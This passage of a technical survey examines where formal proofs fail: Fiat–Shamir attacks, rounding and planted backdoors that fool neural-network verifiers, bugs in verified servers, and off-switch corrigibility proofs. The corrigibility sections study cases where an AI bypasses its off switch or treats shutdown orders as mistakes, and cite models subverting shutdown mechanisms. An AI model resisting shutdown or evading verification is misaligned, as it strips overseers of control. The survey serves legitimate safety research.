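Khovratovich and colleagues warned that other protocols might have the same weakness, and *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, August 2026) showed that some do. The paper studied systems in which software produces the mathematical statement by converting a supplied program into a long list of equations for the prover to satisfy. If the conversion is expressive enough, an attacker who controls the program's code can make the verifier accept a false statement. The attack extends to any protocol in which a cheating prover can prepare an acceptable exchange of messages before the statement is fixed.

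### Disagreement about the practical danger

Justin Thaler, of Georgetown University and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the 2025 result "fantastic" but told Quanta Magazine that in the near term he worried more about bugs in implementations of Fiat–Shamir. He thought real applications were unlikely to use a program containing the malicious code, because other programs would probably be more efficient.

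OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) supports his concern about bugs. The security company found six proof systems that did not always include the public claim in the hash used to compute the challenges. Rothblum's formula requires the claim in the hash because a prover can otherwise adjust the claim after seeing the challenges. The error let an attacker prove mathematically impossible statements without a malicious program.

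The security expert Bruce Schneier also doubted that the 2025 result would lead to practical attacks. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), he wrote that it extended a known problem to situations that were slightly less weird but "still highly contrived". He added that it made general proofs of security for Fiat–Shamir impossible, but the counterexamples from 2001 and 2003 had already ruled out a theorem covering every protocol. After the 2025 result, cryptographers could no longer fall back on the view that every protocol designed in good faith would be safe.

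Canetti considered the attack "probably" serious. He noted that programmers often modify code to run on different operating systems and that complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might slip in a malicious program undetected. Eylon Yogev said that someone could easily use the attack to steal money.

Thaler's efficiency argument applies when the people who choose the program want honest proofs, but Canetti had in mind a saboteur, who would accept a slower program. Which case is more common depends on who supplies and who audits the programs. If a verifier's operators write and audit one program and accept proofs only about that program, an attacker first has to get past the audit. If outsiders can supply programs, the attacker already has the control that the theorems require, and Fenzi notes that in modern proof systems the programs are often adversarially generated. An auditor cannot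 reject every program that contains the hash function, because recursive proofs need programs that contain it.

*Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, takes a position between these. It suggests that everything may be more or less fine as long as people choose their programs independently of the hash function. But it questions how anyone could know that they do, and sarcastically implies that the users in question are not known for their honesty.

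Ordinary digital signatures differ because Fiat and Shamir's signer proves knowledge of one particular kind of secret, which leaves no program for an attacker to choose. Khovratovich and colleagues attribute the problem to the modern use of the transformation in systems that prove claims about arbitrary computations. Thaler did not consider the question settled and said he would not sleep well without some clarity about how dangerous the attack was.

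### Repairs and what they prove

The simplest repair is to check only programs that are too weak to compute the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues suggested limiting a program's depth, which is the length of its longest chain of steps that depend on one another, or using a hash function with greater depth. They knew of no attack on a system with such a limit, but said that whether it is secure was an open question.

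Arnon and Yogev raise two objections to this repair. First, the verifier also computes the hash, so if the hash function has to be harder to compute than the program, the verifier would do less work by running the program and skipping the proof. Second, a hash function that is hard to compute in general can still be easy on particular inputs, and the prover has some influence over the inputs.

Their own repair adds a puzzle. The prover hashes the first message to get the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the message together with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the program being checked contains, but checking a solution is quick, so the verifier's work stays small. To compute the challenge, a malicious program would now need the solution. It has too few steps to find the solution, and the prover cannot supply it as an input, because the puzzle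 depends on commitments to the program and its inputs.

The puzzle must also resist lucky guesses, which rules out the kind used in Bitcoin. If a Bitcoin-style puzzle normally takes a million steps, a single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of solving it, and a cheating prover could keep trying with new puzzles. Arnon and Yogev designed a puzzle that anyone doing only a quarter of the normal work has a negligible chance of solving, even after long preparation before the puzzle appears.

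They proved their variant secure in a modified idealized model where every party, including the program being checked, can query the random oracle. The standard Fiat–Shamir transformation is insecure in this model because the attack on the toy protocol works there. The new variant is secure if the original interactive protocol remains secure when everyone can query the oracle, and if that protocol meets some further technical conditions. This is better evidence than the older proof because an attack must now use something other than a program that simply evaluates the hash function.

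However, the theorem does not cover the GKR-based system that prompted the work. GKR needs a short description of the program, and a program that queries a random oracle has no complete short description. The proof also covers only three-message protocols. Arnon and Yogev argue that the variant should still protect GKR because the known attack does not use the short description, but this argument addresses only that attack and does not prove security. They also describe two contrived constructions that their protection does not cover, one of them an advanced version of Barak's protocol. An attacker might also exploit the structure of a real hash function, which the new model omits, as the old one did.

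Fenzi proposes that when a program generates the statement to be proved, the system should derive the first challenge by hashing the statement, not the program. Fenzi proved that the resulting system is as sound as the underlying proof system is for statements not generated by a program. The rule therefore removes the danger that the conversion step introduced, but it does not repair an underlying system that is itself unsound with a real hash function.

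In *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, Guan and Yogev (2025) proved a version of Micali's proof system sound without using a random oracle. Canetti and colleagues had used Micali's system in their 1998 counterexample, and some choices of commitment scheme make it unsound with every Fiat–Shamir hash function. Guan and Yogev's version combines a special commitment scheme with a hash function based on a well-studied lattice problem. Their result means that no attack can break every version of the system. But they can so far build the commitment scheme only from strong assumptions, and the guarantee covers only provers who choose a false statement before learning the system's public parameters.

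None of these theorems covers a GKR-based system that uses an ordinary hash function, and more careful proof-checking does not change this. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a partly computer-checked soundness proof for one use of the protocol, but the proof assumes a verifier that draws challenges at random. The running software computes them with a hash function, using the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The paper leaves this transformation out of its analysis and cites the 2025 attack as a reason for care.

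## Verified neural networks and verified software that still failed

Software that verifies neural networks usually proves theorems about networks computed in exact arithmetic, but deployed networks run on computers that round their results. Because the theorem doesn't account for rounding, a deployed network can do something the theorem rules out, even when the proof is correct. Some verified server software has also done things its proofs ruled out, because the models used in those proofs omitted the behavior of connections, disks and memory.

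### What a robustness certificate states

An image-classifying network computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can sometimes change the label. A robustness certificate for an image x states that the network gives the same label to every image within a distance ε of x, called the radius. That label may still be incorrect.

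One fast way to certify an image uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how quickly the scores can change as the image changes. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the top score exceeds the score of some other label. Moving the image by a distance ε reduces m by at most L × ε, so the certificate holds if, for every other label,

m > L × ε.

If L is 10 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 3, so a margin of 5 is enough. L usually overstates how fast the scores change, so this check rejects some images that are robust. But given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a certificate or a counterexample for every image, according to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which describes one called MIPVerify.

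These arguments treat scores as exact real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. In the common 64-bit format, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 equals 0, because 10^20 + 2020 is rounded back to 10^20. In the order 10^20 − 10^20 + 2020, the answer is 2020. Different chips and software libraries add a network's numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different machines. When two labels have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine which one the network chooses.

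### Certificates that turned out to be false

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested the verifier MIPVerify on two networks, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They took 32 certified images from each dataset and ran each network with five standard implementations of its main calculation, for 320 cases in total. In each case they dimmed the image until the verifier could only just certify it, then looked for an image within the certified radius that the running network labeled differently. They found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. One implementation, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

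Jia and Rinard adjusted their images to sit at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so their success rate is weak evidence about ordinary images. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

An attacker who designs the network can do much more damage. Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a digit-reading network, so that a faint mark in the image made the network change its answer. The mark was small enough to fall within the radius for every test image, so the verifier should have found a counterexample for each one. MIPVerify reported counterexamples or errors for only 4.38% of the images, the same share as for the network without the backdoor. Zombori and colleagues point out that if regulators rely on verifiers, such an attack could get an unsafe system certified.

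Zombori and colleagues also proposed a defense of making tiny random changes to the network's weights before verifying it. Ordinary networks tolerate this well, and the digit network's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The changes permanently disabled the backdoor in about half of the altered copies. In copies where it still worked, MIPVerify now detected it for 76% to 98% of the test images, depending on the size of the changes. The researchers expected other numerical attacks to get around this defense, and concluded that a reliable verifier has to account for every detail of how the network computes.

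*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes work by Szász and colleagues, who planted backdoors in neural networks. The order of addition or the numerical precision on the machine triggers these backdoors, whatever the input. A network could therefore pass verification and testing on one machine and misbehave on another. Murray writes that a mismatch of this kind undermines any verifier.

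### Does caution absorb the rounding error?

A verifier that underestimates robustness might leave enough margin to cover rounding errors. Jia and Rinard found some support for this. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of their 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed images they had used against MIPVerify. However, it falsely certified a network they had built to fool it.

Murray examined a Lipschitz-based certifier by Tobler and colleagues. It seemed promising because they had formally verified the program and it calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. However, they had noted that its certificates are reliable only if the network also computes exactly.

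All three networks Murray tried had false certificates, but only at radii of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray searched around every certified test image and found no counterexample among ordinary images. Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger while barely changing the exact-arithmetic scores. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Murray's search refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates for the other two altered networks.

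The slack is probably enough for a network that nobody has tampered with, at least with 32-bit numbers and radii like these. But the certifier's calculation is almost the same for the original and the altered network, so users cannot tell from it which one they have. Slack alone is therefore not enough for anyone who accepts a network from a stranger.

### What the makers of verifiers changed

Jia and Rinard rejected the quick fix of verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, because nothing guarantees that the extra amount is large enough. They wanted verifiers to bound the rounding errors in both the network and the verifier.

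Murray does this for Lipschitz-based certificates. The new check is

m − L × ε − E > 0,

where E is a proven upper limit on the harm that rounding can do to the margin, at x or anywhere else within the radius. In the earlier example, with a margin of 5 and L × ε equal to 3, the certificate stands as long as E is below 2. The new certifier refused every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and at the standard radii it certified no images at all on the altered networks.

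The method loses some true certificates. On five of the six networks Murray tested, the share of images certified fell by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 network it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment raised it to 33.0%. The network's size does not explain the drop, since another network with the same design lost only 1.2 points. With 64-bit numbers the method lost no certificates, and with 16-bit numbers it certified nothing.

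Some earlier tools also accounted for rounding, but much less efficiently. Murray found that one such tool, ERAN, verified at most 0.02% of images on four of five networks in its 32-bit mode. According to Zombori and colleagues, the developers of the verifiers Reluplex and nnenum knowingly accepted less reliable arithmetic and gave speed as the reason.

Verifiers still commonly assume exact arithmetic. Murray lists seven that do so throughout, including α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in both 2025 and 2026. PyRAT, which came third in both years, is an exception. Its developers state in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it remains correct under floating-point arithmetic.

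Rounding also affects how the competition's organizers check counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small amount. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version of it, and the rules could count both as correct. The new rules, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), require the input to meet the conditions exactly, and the organizers recompute the output with fixed software. If the output misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organizers do not use the result to penalize tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the official computation also rounds its results.

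A more direct approach is to verify the floating-point program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives results for eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems. The most successful, CBMC, answered 375 (41%) correctly in its best configuration, but also reported 69 violations that did not exist. PeSCo wrongly reported that the property held in 10 to 27 cases, depending on its configuration. Most of the verifiers ran out of time or memory on many of the problems, which limits the benefit of modeling the machine more faithfully.

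Engineers can also change the machine to fit the idealized model, for example by using software libraries that always perform operations in the same order. *TAO* (2025) notes that this slows the network down and takes considerable engineering work. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that rounding removes the errors completely, but they say researchers have studied such networks less.

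### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

Verified software has a longer record than verified neural networks, and it shows more clearly where the failures occur. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each is a distributed system, in which several servers together provide one service and keep it running when a server fails. The servers follow a protocol that keeps their copies of the data consistent, and such protocols are hard to program correctly. All three systems had computer-checked proofs that their code followed its specification.

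Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved state before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool misread an error message and could report that any program had passed, even one containing an obvious falsehood |
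| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar example program was always true, so it tested nothing |
| Verified protocol logic | 0 | None |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang. Several came from wrong assumptions about the network. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but Chapar sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could make an old value overwrite a newer one, which violated the consistency property Chapar's developers had set out to prove.

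One of the 11 bugs caused a crash in code that a tool had generated from verified source. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server tried to list all the requests the first had missed and ran out of stack memory, which holds the data for function calls in progress. The proof allowed a function to call itself any number of times, but a real computer has room for only a limited number of nested calls.

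The developers confirmed all the problems but did not accept all the blame. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model states, and suggested ways to make it do so. IronFleet's developers disputed one of the specification bugs. Fonseca and colleagues had changed seven lines of IronFleet's code so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests. The changed program still passed verification, so users who counted on the filtering would have relied on a property that nobody had proved. The developers said they had never meant to promise it, and added a comment to make that clear.

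### What verification prevented

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the verified systems' protocol logic and found none. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra), they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. According to them, a verified component can violate a proven property only if the programmer makes an error in the code and the specification or verification tool contains a matching error that hides it.

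The comparison with unverified systems is weaker evidence than it looks because those systems have far more features and users. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the bug totals. In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that verified software should instead be compared with software checked by other techniques at the same cost, which the study cannot do. But the evidence within the verified systems doesn't depend on either comparison. The same teams wrote the verified and unverified parts, and only the unverified parts had ordinary programming errors. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

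Fonseca and colleagues also cite a study in which Yang and colleagues found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Eleven of those bugs were in CompCert, which is formally verified. Both teams concluded that verification greatly reduces errors but doesn't replace testing. Even Antithesis, a company that sells testing, calls formal verification a great starting point in its blog post *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, but warns that the finished code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions.

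The bugs were also concentrated enough to make testing practical. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on. The tests Fonseca and colleagues built for these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Checking the proofs more thoroughly, as researchers have done in the proof language Lean for a theorem about debate, would not have caught the bugs in the connecting code.

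### Gaps that a finer model can close

In these cases, once someone identifies the part of the machine that the model left out, researchers can add it and prove a new theorem. Murray did this for rounding. IronFleet already included a proof that every message fits into a single network packet, whereas Verdi's servers stopped responding when a message was too large.

The finer model does not make a bad system safe. Murray's altered networks are fragile, and the new check does not certify them. It still certifies most ordinary networks because a proof can limit how much rounding changes a score, and using more digits makes that change smaller.

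A longer hash output doesn't solve the problem with random oracles in the way that more digits reduce rounding error. In a model that gave the attacker the hash function's code, the signature scheme that Canetti and colleagues built in 1998 would be insecure, as it is in practice. But the usual proofs for ordinary schemes would fail too, because they depend on seeing the attacker's queries to the hash function. Cryptographers can sometimes find a new proof for a particular scheme, but the 1998 theorem rules out a single hash function that would work for every scheme proved secure with a random oracle.

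A gap that a finer model could close may stay open for a long time because someone has to notice it first. Verdi's developers, for example, had not considered that their server could run out of working memory. A theorem proved in the finer model may also apply to only one way of running the system. Zombori and colleagues note that when a computer adds numbers in parallel, the number of possible orders can grow exponentially, and a verifier would have to cover all of them. Proposals for AI with guaranteed safety face a larger version of this task, since their models would have to include the world in which the AI acts.

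## Proofs that an AI will defer to a rational human

A proof about how an AI will treat its supervisors needs a model of the supervisors as well as the AI. The best-known proof of this kind in alignment research concerns an off switch. An AI pursuing any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

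Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to make an AI corrigible by adjusting its goals, but could at best make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues found that not knowing exactly what people want gives an AI a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

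### The off-switch game

In the game, an AI is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the AI has only probabilities for its possible values. The AI wants whatever is best for the human, and it has three options:

- Act without asking, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Defer, which means telling the human the plan and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

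A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). The proof that deferring is never worse takes three steps:

1. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0.
2. The same must then hold for the averages over the AI's probabilities, so deferring yields at least as much on average as acting or switching off.
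3. If the AI thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

The human's choice gives the AI free information about U, and free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. The argument would not work for a switch triggered by lightning, because a random shutdown gives the AI no information about U.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The human may also err, making the wrong choice with probability e:

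| AI's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Defer to a human who errs | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 7 − 10e |

Once the human's error rate e exceeds 0.3, deferring yields less than the 4 the AI gets from acting, so it acts without asking. This threshold equals the AI's own chance of being wrong if it acts. If the AI were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would yield 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so it would stop deferring once the error rate exceeded 5%. As an AI learns more about what people want, the human must be more accurate for it to defer.

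Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyzed a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² × r − |μ| × c,

where r is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and c is the probability that the human overrules the AI's best guess. Deference pays when the AI is unsure and the human's choices track U closely. It does not pay for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Designers could make an AI defer more by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

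### What the proof assumes

The off-switch game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the same year. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behavior and infers what reward that behavior would maximize. In the cooperative version, the human and the AI play a game in which both try to maximize the human's reward. Only the human knows what that reward is, so the AI has to learn it from what the human does.

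The proof of deference has four main premises:

- The human is rational, and allows the action exactly when it is good.
- The human is informed, and knows everything relevant that the AI knows.
- The AI starts with correct beliefs about human values, or at least gives the true values some probability.
- The AI maximizes expected value for the human.

The result also requires that asking the human does not lower the payoff. In the example with a perfect human, the AI would not ask if asking lowered the payoff by more than 3. Another condition is that the human is the AI's only source of information about U. An AI that could disable the switch, learn U for itself and then decide would also average 7, with no risk of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as a condition as important as the AI's uncertainty and the human's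 rationality.

### Humans who give bad orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders. It infers the human's preferences from the orders so far, then either obeys the latest one or does something else. They proved that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. With any other human, a robot with an accurate model gains by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run this gain is larger the less rational the human is. Since real people are not perfectly rational, the best possible robot would sometimes disobey them.

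Milli and colleagues see this as a reason for some autonomy. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. But the benefit depends on the robot's model of the human. In their simulations, the human cared about ten features of each action. Robots whose models left out some of these disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

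They therefore recommend including too many features in the robot's model rather than too few, and starting with a trial period in which the robot always obeys. If its model would have led it to disobey many of the trial orders, the model is probably wrong and the robot should keep obeying. A trial of ten orders helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others. This advice is sensible, but it gives up the original claim that uncertainty alone makes an AI defer, because the designer now has to add a rule that favors obedience.

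### Humans who know less than the AI

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the human perfectly rational but gave the human and the AI different information. In one example, a human wants to delete some files, and the AI has code that might do it. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

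| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human cannot tell whether the code is legacy or modern, so the human's best policy is to allow it only on version 2.0. This yields (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth +3, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best AI for this human therefore bypasses the off switch half the time.

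Garber and colleagues proved that if the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss, and that if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. They also found that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the AI always asked when the human could see only the first digit of the version number. When the human could see the whole number, the AI ran one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 1.33. Letting the AI send the human messages can also reduce deference. In some games, adding one more possible message makes an AI that always asked hardly ever ask.

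The AI's unilateral actions in these games benefit the human, but Garber and colleagues argue that the model's payoffs may not capture everything the human cares about, so bypassing the off switch to raise the payoff could still be harmful. They do not know how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

An AI that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer without loss. This is feasible when the AI only has to communicate one fact about a piece of code. It is much harder when the AI has far more sensors and computing power than its supervisor, and off switches matter most for such an AI.

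### AIs that are wrong about human values

The off-switch proof applies to an AI that is unsure what people want, but such an AI may still have ruled out the correct answer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the AI think the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty AI always takes the risky option, whatever the human recommends. This loses 50 in half of those cases, or 5% of all cases. Even if every other case yielded 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

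Adding an off switch does not help. The AI assumes that the human occasionally makes mistakes, and neither of the values it considers possible would justify an order to shut down. It therefore treats the order as a mistake and continues. In terms of the off-switch game, the AI is certain that the action is good but unsure how good.

Carey then tried several repairs. Hard-coding the AI to obey the switch raised the average to +0.9, but when the faulty AI could avoid situations in which the human could press the switch, it did. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down made it shut down even when it was working properly. Compensating it for the reward it would lose by shutting down worked if avoiding the switch slightly lowered the AI's reward, but failed if avoiding the switch slightly raised it.

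The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed would catch some wrong models, but Carey describes an error it would miss. Suppose the AI's code treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carries out the bad one. The AI would pass the trial by predicting every order correctly, and then do harm.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) offers another reply. It proves that an AI that learns human preferences with a machine learning model will never disable its switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is less than fully rational, the AI must be uncertain about those preferences to leave the switch enabled, so designers should avoid models that ignore uncertainty. This is good advice but would not have helped Carey's faulty AI, which was uncertain between 2 and 54.

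More observation does not always help either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that when the same action is best for two different goals, an AI that sees a perfectly rational human take that action can still be unsure which goal the human has.

Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". A small, verifiable shutdown module should work even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and the AI should have no incentive to remove it. Carey thought a CIRL system could include one. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified server software suggest that the module's weakest point would be the code connecting it to the rest of the system.

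### Agents and people without utility functions

The fourth premise is that the AI maximizes the human's utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the AI in these games is uncertain which utility function the human has but is certain that the human has one. If some human values cannot be compared on a single scale, there is no true function for the AI to learn.

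In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon partly accept this objection. They extend the game to humans who cannot rank some pairs of options, and they call a single precise utility model of human preferences unrealistic. They still assume that the AI maximizes expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

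Current AI systems also probably do not fit the premise. Developers train language models on text and feedback rather than programming them to calculate an action's expected value to a human. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) cites experiments in which some advanced models occasionally subverted a shutdown mechanism when they had unfinished tasks. These experiments do not refute the theorem, because nobody had shown that its premises held for those models.

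Developers could instead train an AI to defer without relying on the theorem. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI learns to ask for approval because of how the game rewards it, without needing built-in uncertainty about human values. *The Veto Variable* describes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's similar idea that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance during training may plausibly make corrigibility stable.

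### Nayebi's ranked goals

Some researchers have proved corrigibility for AIs whose designers build it in. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer for any utility-maximizing agent, and proved that it works in many "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break the safety features. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the AI five separate scores, in order of priority:

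1. Deference is +1 for waiting for the human's approval, and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Switch access carries a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if all the AI's messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution carries a penalty for changing what it would still be possible to achieve afterwards.
5. Task value measures ordinary usefulness, and lies between −B and B.

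Nayebi keeps the list short partly because of an earlier result of the same author's, that aligning an AI with very many objectives is prohibitively costly. The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. Waiting instead of acting alone adds 2α₁ to the total. The most the AI could lose on truthfulness, caution and the task is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. The AI therefore always waits if

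α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

Similar conditions on the other weights ensure that the AI tells the truth and chooses the option with the least impact. These guarantees hold in a single round even if the human is irrational or poorly informed, so the proof avoids the problems that Milli et al. and Garber et al. identified.

It does so by rewarding deference directly, so in the off-switch example this AI would defer even to a human who chose at random, and average 2 instead of 4. If the human were wrong more than 70% of the time, deferring would do harm on average. Nayebi gives a similar example, in which a fully corrigible AI does harm because its overseer approves everything.

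To prove that the AI also benefits people, Nayebi further assumes that the human switches the AI off whenever the available information suggests that this is better than letting it act, and that switching it off immediately is not harmful on average. A competent human is no longer needed for the AI to defer, but is still needed for that deference to benefit people.

### From exact scores to learned ones

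A real AI would have to learn the five scores from data, with some error. Nayebi proves that in a single round the probability of breaking a safety rule is at most proportional to that error, and describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine learning task of estimating the scores accurately.

That may understate the difficulty. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error in any possible situation. Tests on sample data measure average error, so they can miss a rare situation where a score is badly wrong. If a learned deference score had a sign error like the one in Carey's example, the error would be too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

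The guarantee is weaker again over many rounds. The AI adds up its scores but discounts each later round by a factor γ, so a reward two rounds away counts γ² times as much as one now. The proof requires weights large enough that breaking a rule now loses the AI more than it could gain later. According to Nayebi, adjusting the weights is enough only if γ is below a threshold of at most 1/3. Otherwise, designers must also limit the size of the rewards. At 1/3, a reward five rounds away counts for only 0.4% of its value, whereas reinforcement learning commonly uses factors close to 1.

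When γ is below 1/3, the bound on the probability of failure also more than triples with each additional round, reaching more than 29,000 times the one-round bound over ten rounds. The bound may be far too pessimistic, since each safety score tests one step at a time, and breaking a rule now would rarely improve later safety scores. But proving a tighter bound would require showing this.

The long-run guarantee of benefit is even weaker. Nayebi notes that it is informative only if the AI's worst expected task value while following the safety rules is at least B. Since B is the highest possible value, the AI would have to achieve the maximum in every round.

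Nayebi lists several other gaps:

- The available measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but not yet for agents that work for hours with other software.
- Designers have to set the weights by hand.
- The caution score does not yet cover the open-ended actions involved in controlling robots or writing code.
- Policymakers would need to connect the technical guarantees to requirements such as audit trails.

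The proof covers new agents that the AI creates, as long as they inherit the same five scores, but it does not cover an AI whose scores an attacker has overwritten.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an AI must not try to cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable if the AI's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Nayebi's deference score penalizes an AI for switching itself off even in that case. Vincent Conitzer goes further and proposes an AI whose main goal is to be off, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). That article interprets the corrigibility results as showing that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, and it recommends that regulators require permissions and external controls that work without the AI's cooperation.

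## Proofs about reasoners with unlimited computing power

The AI in the off-switch game starts with probabilities for what people want, but the proof includes no account of where they come from. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal reasoner that needs no prior knowledge of its subject. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates perfectly on what it observes. No real computer can do this, but theorists have used the idea to define ideal agents, and in a prominent safety argument from 2026, a similar reasoner is the target for training a real AI.

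### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Suppose the reasoner has seen a string of bits x and has to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method, called Solomonoff induction, uses a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. Someone feeds U a program made of coin flips, and the probability of x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x,

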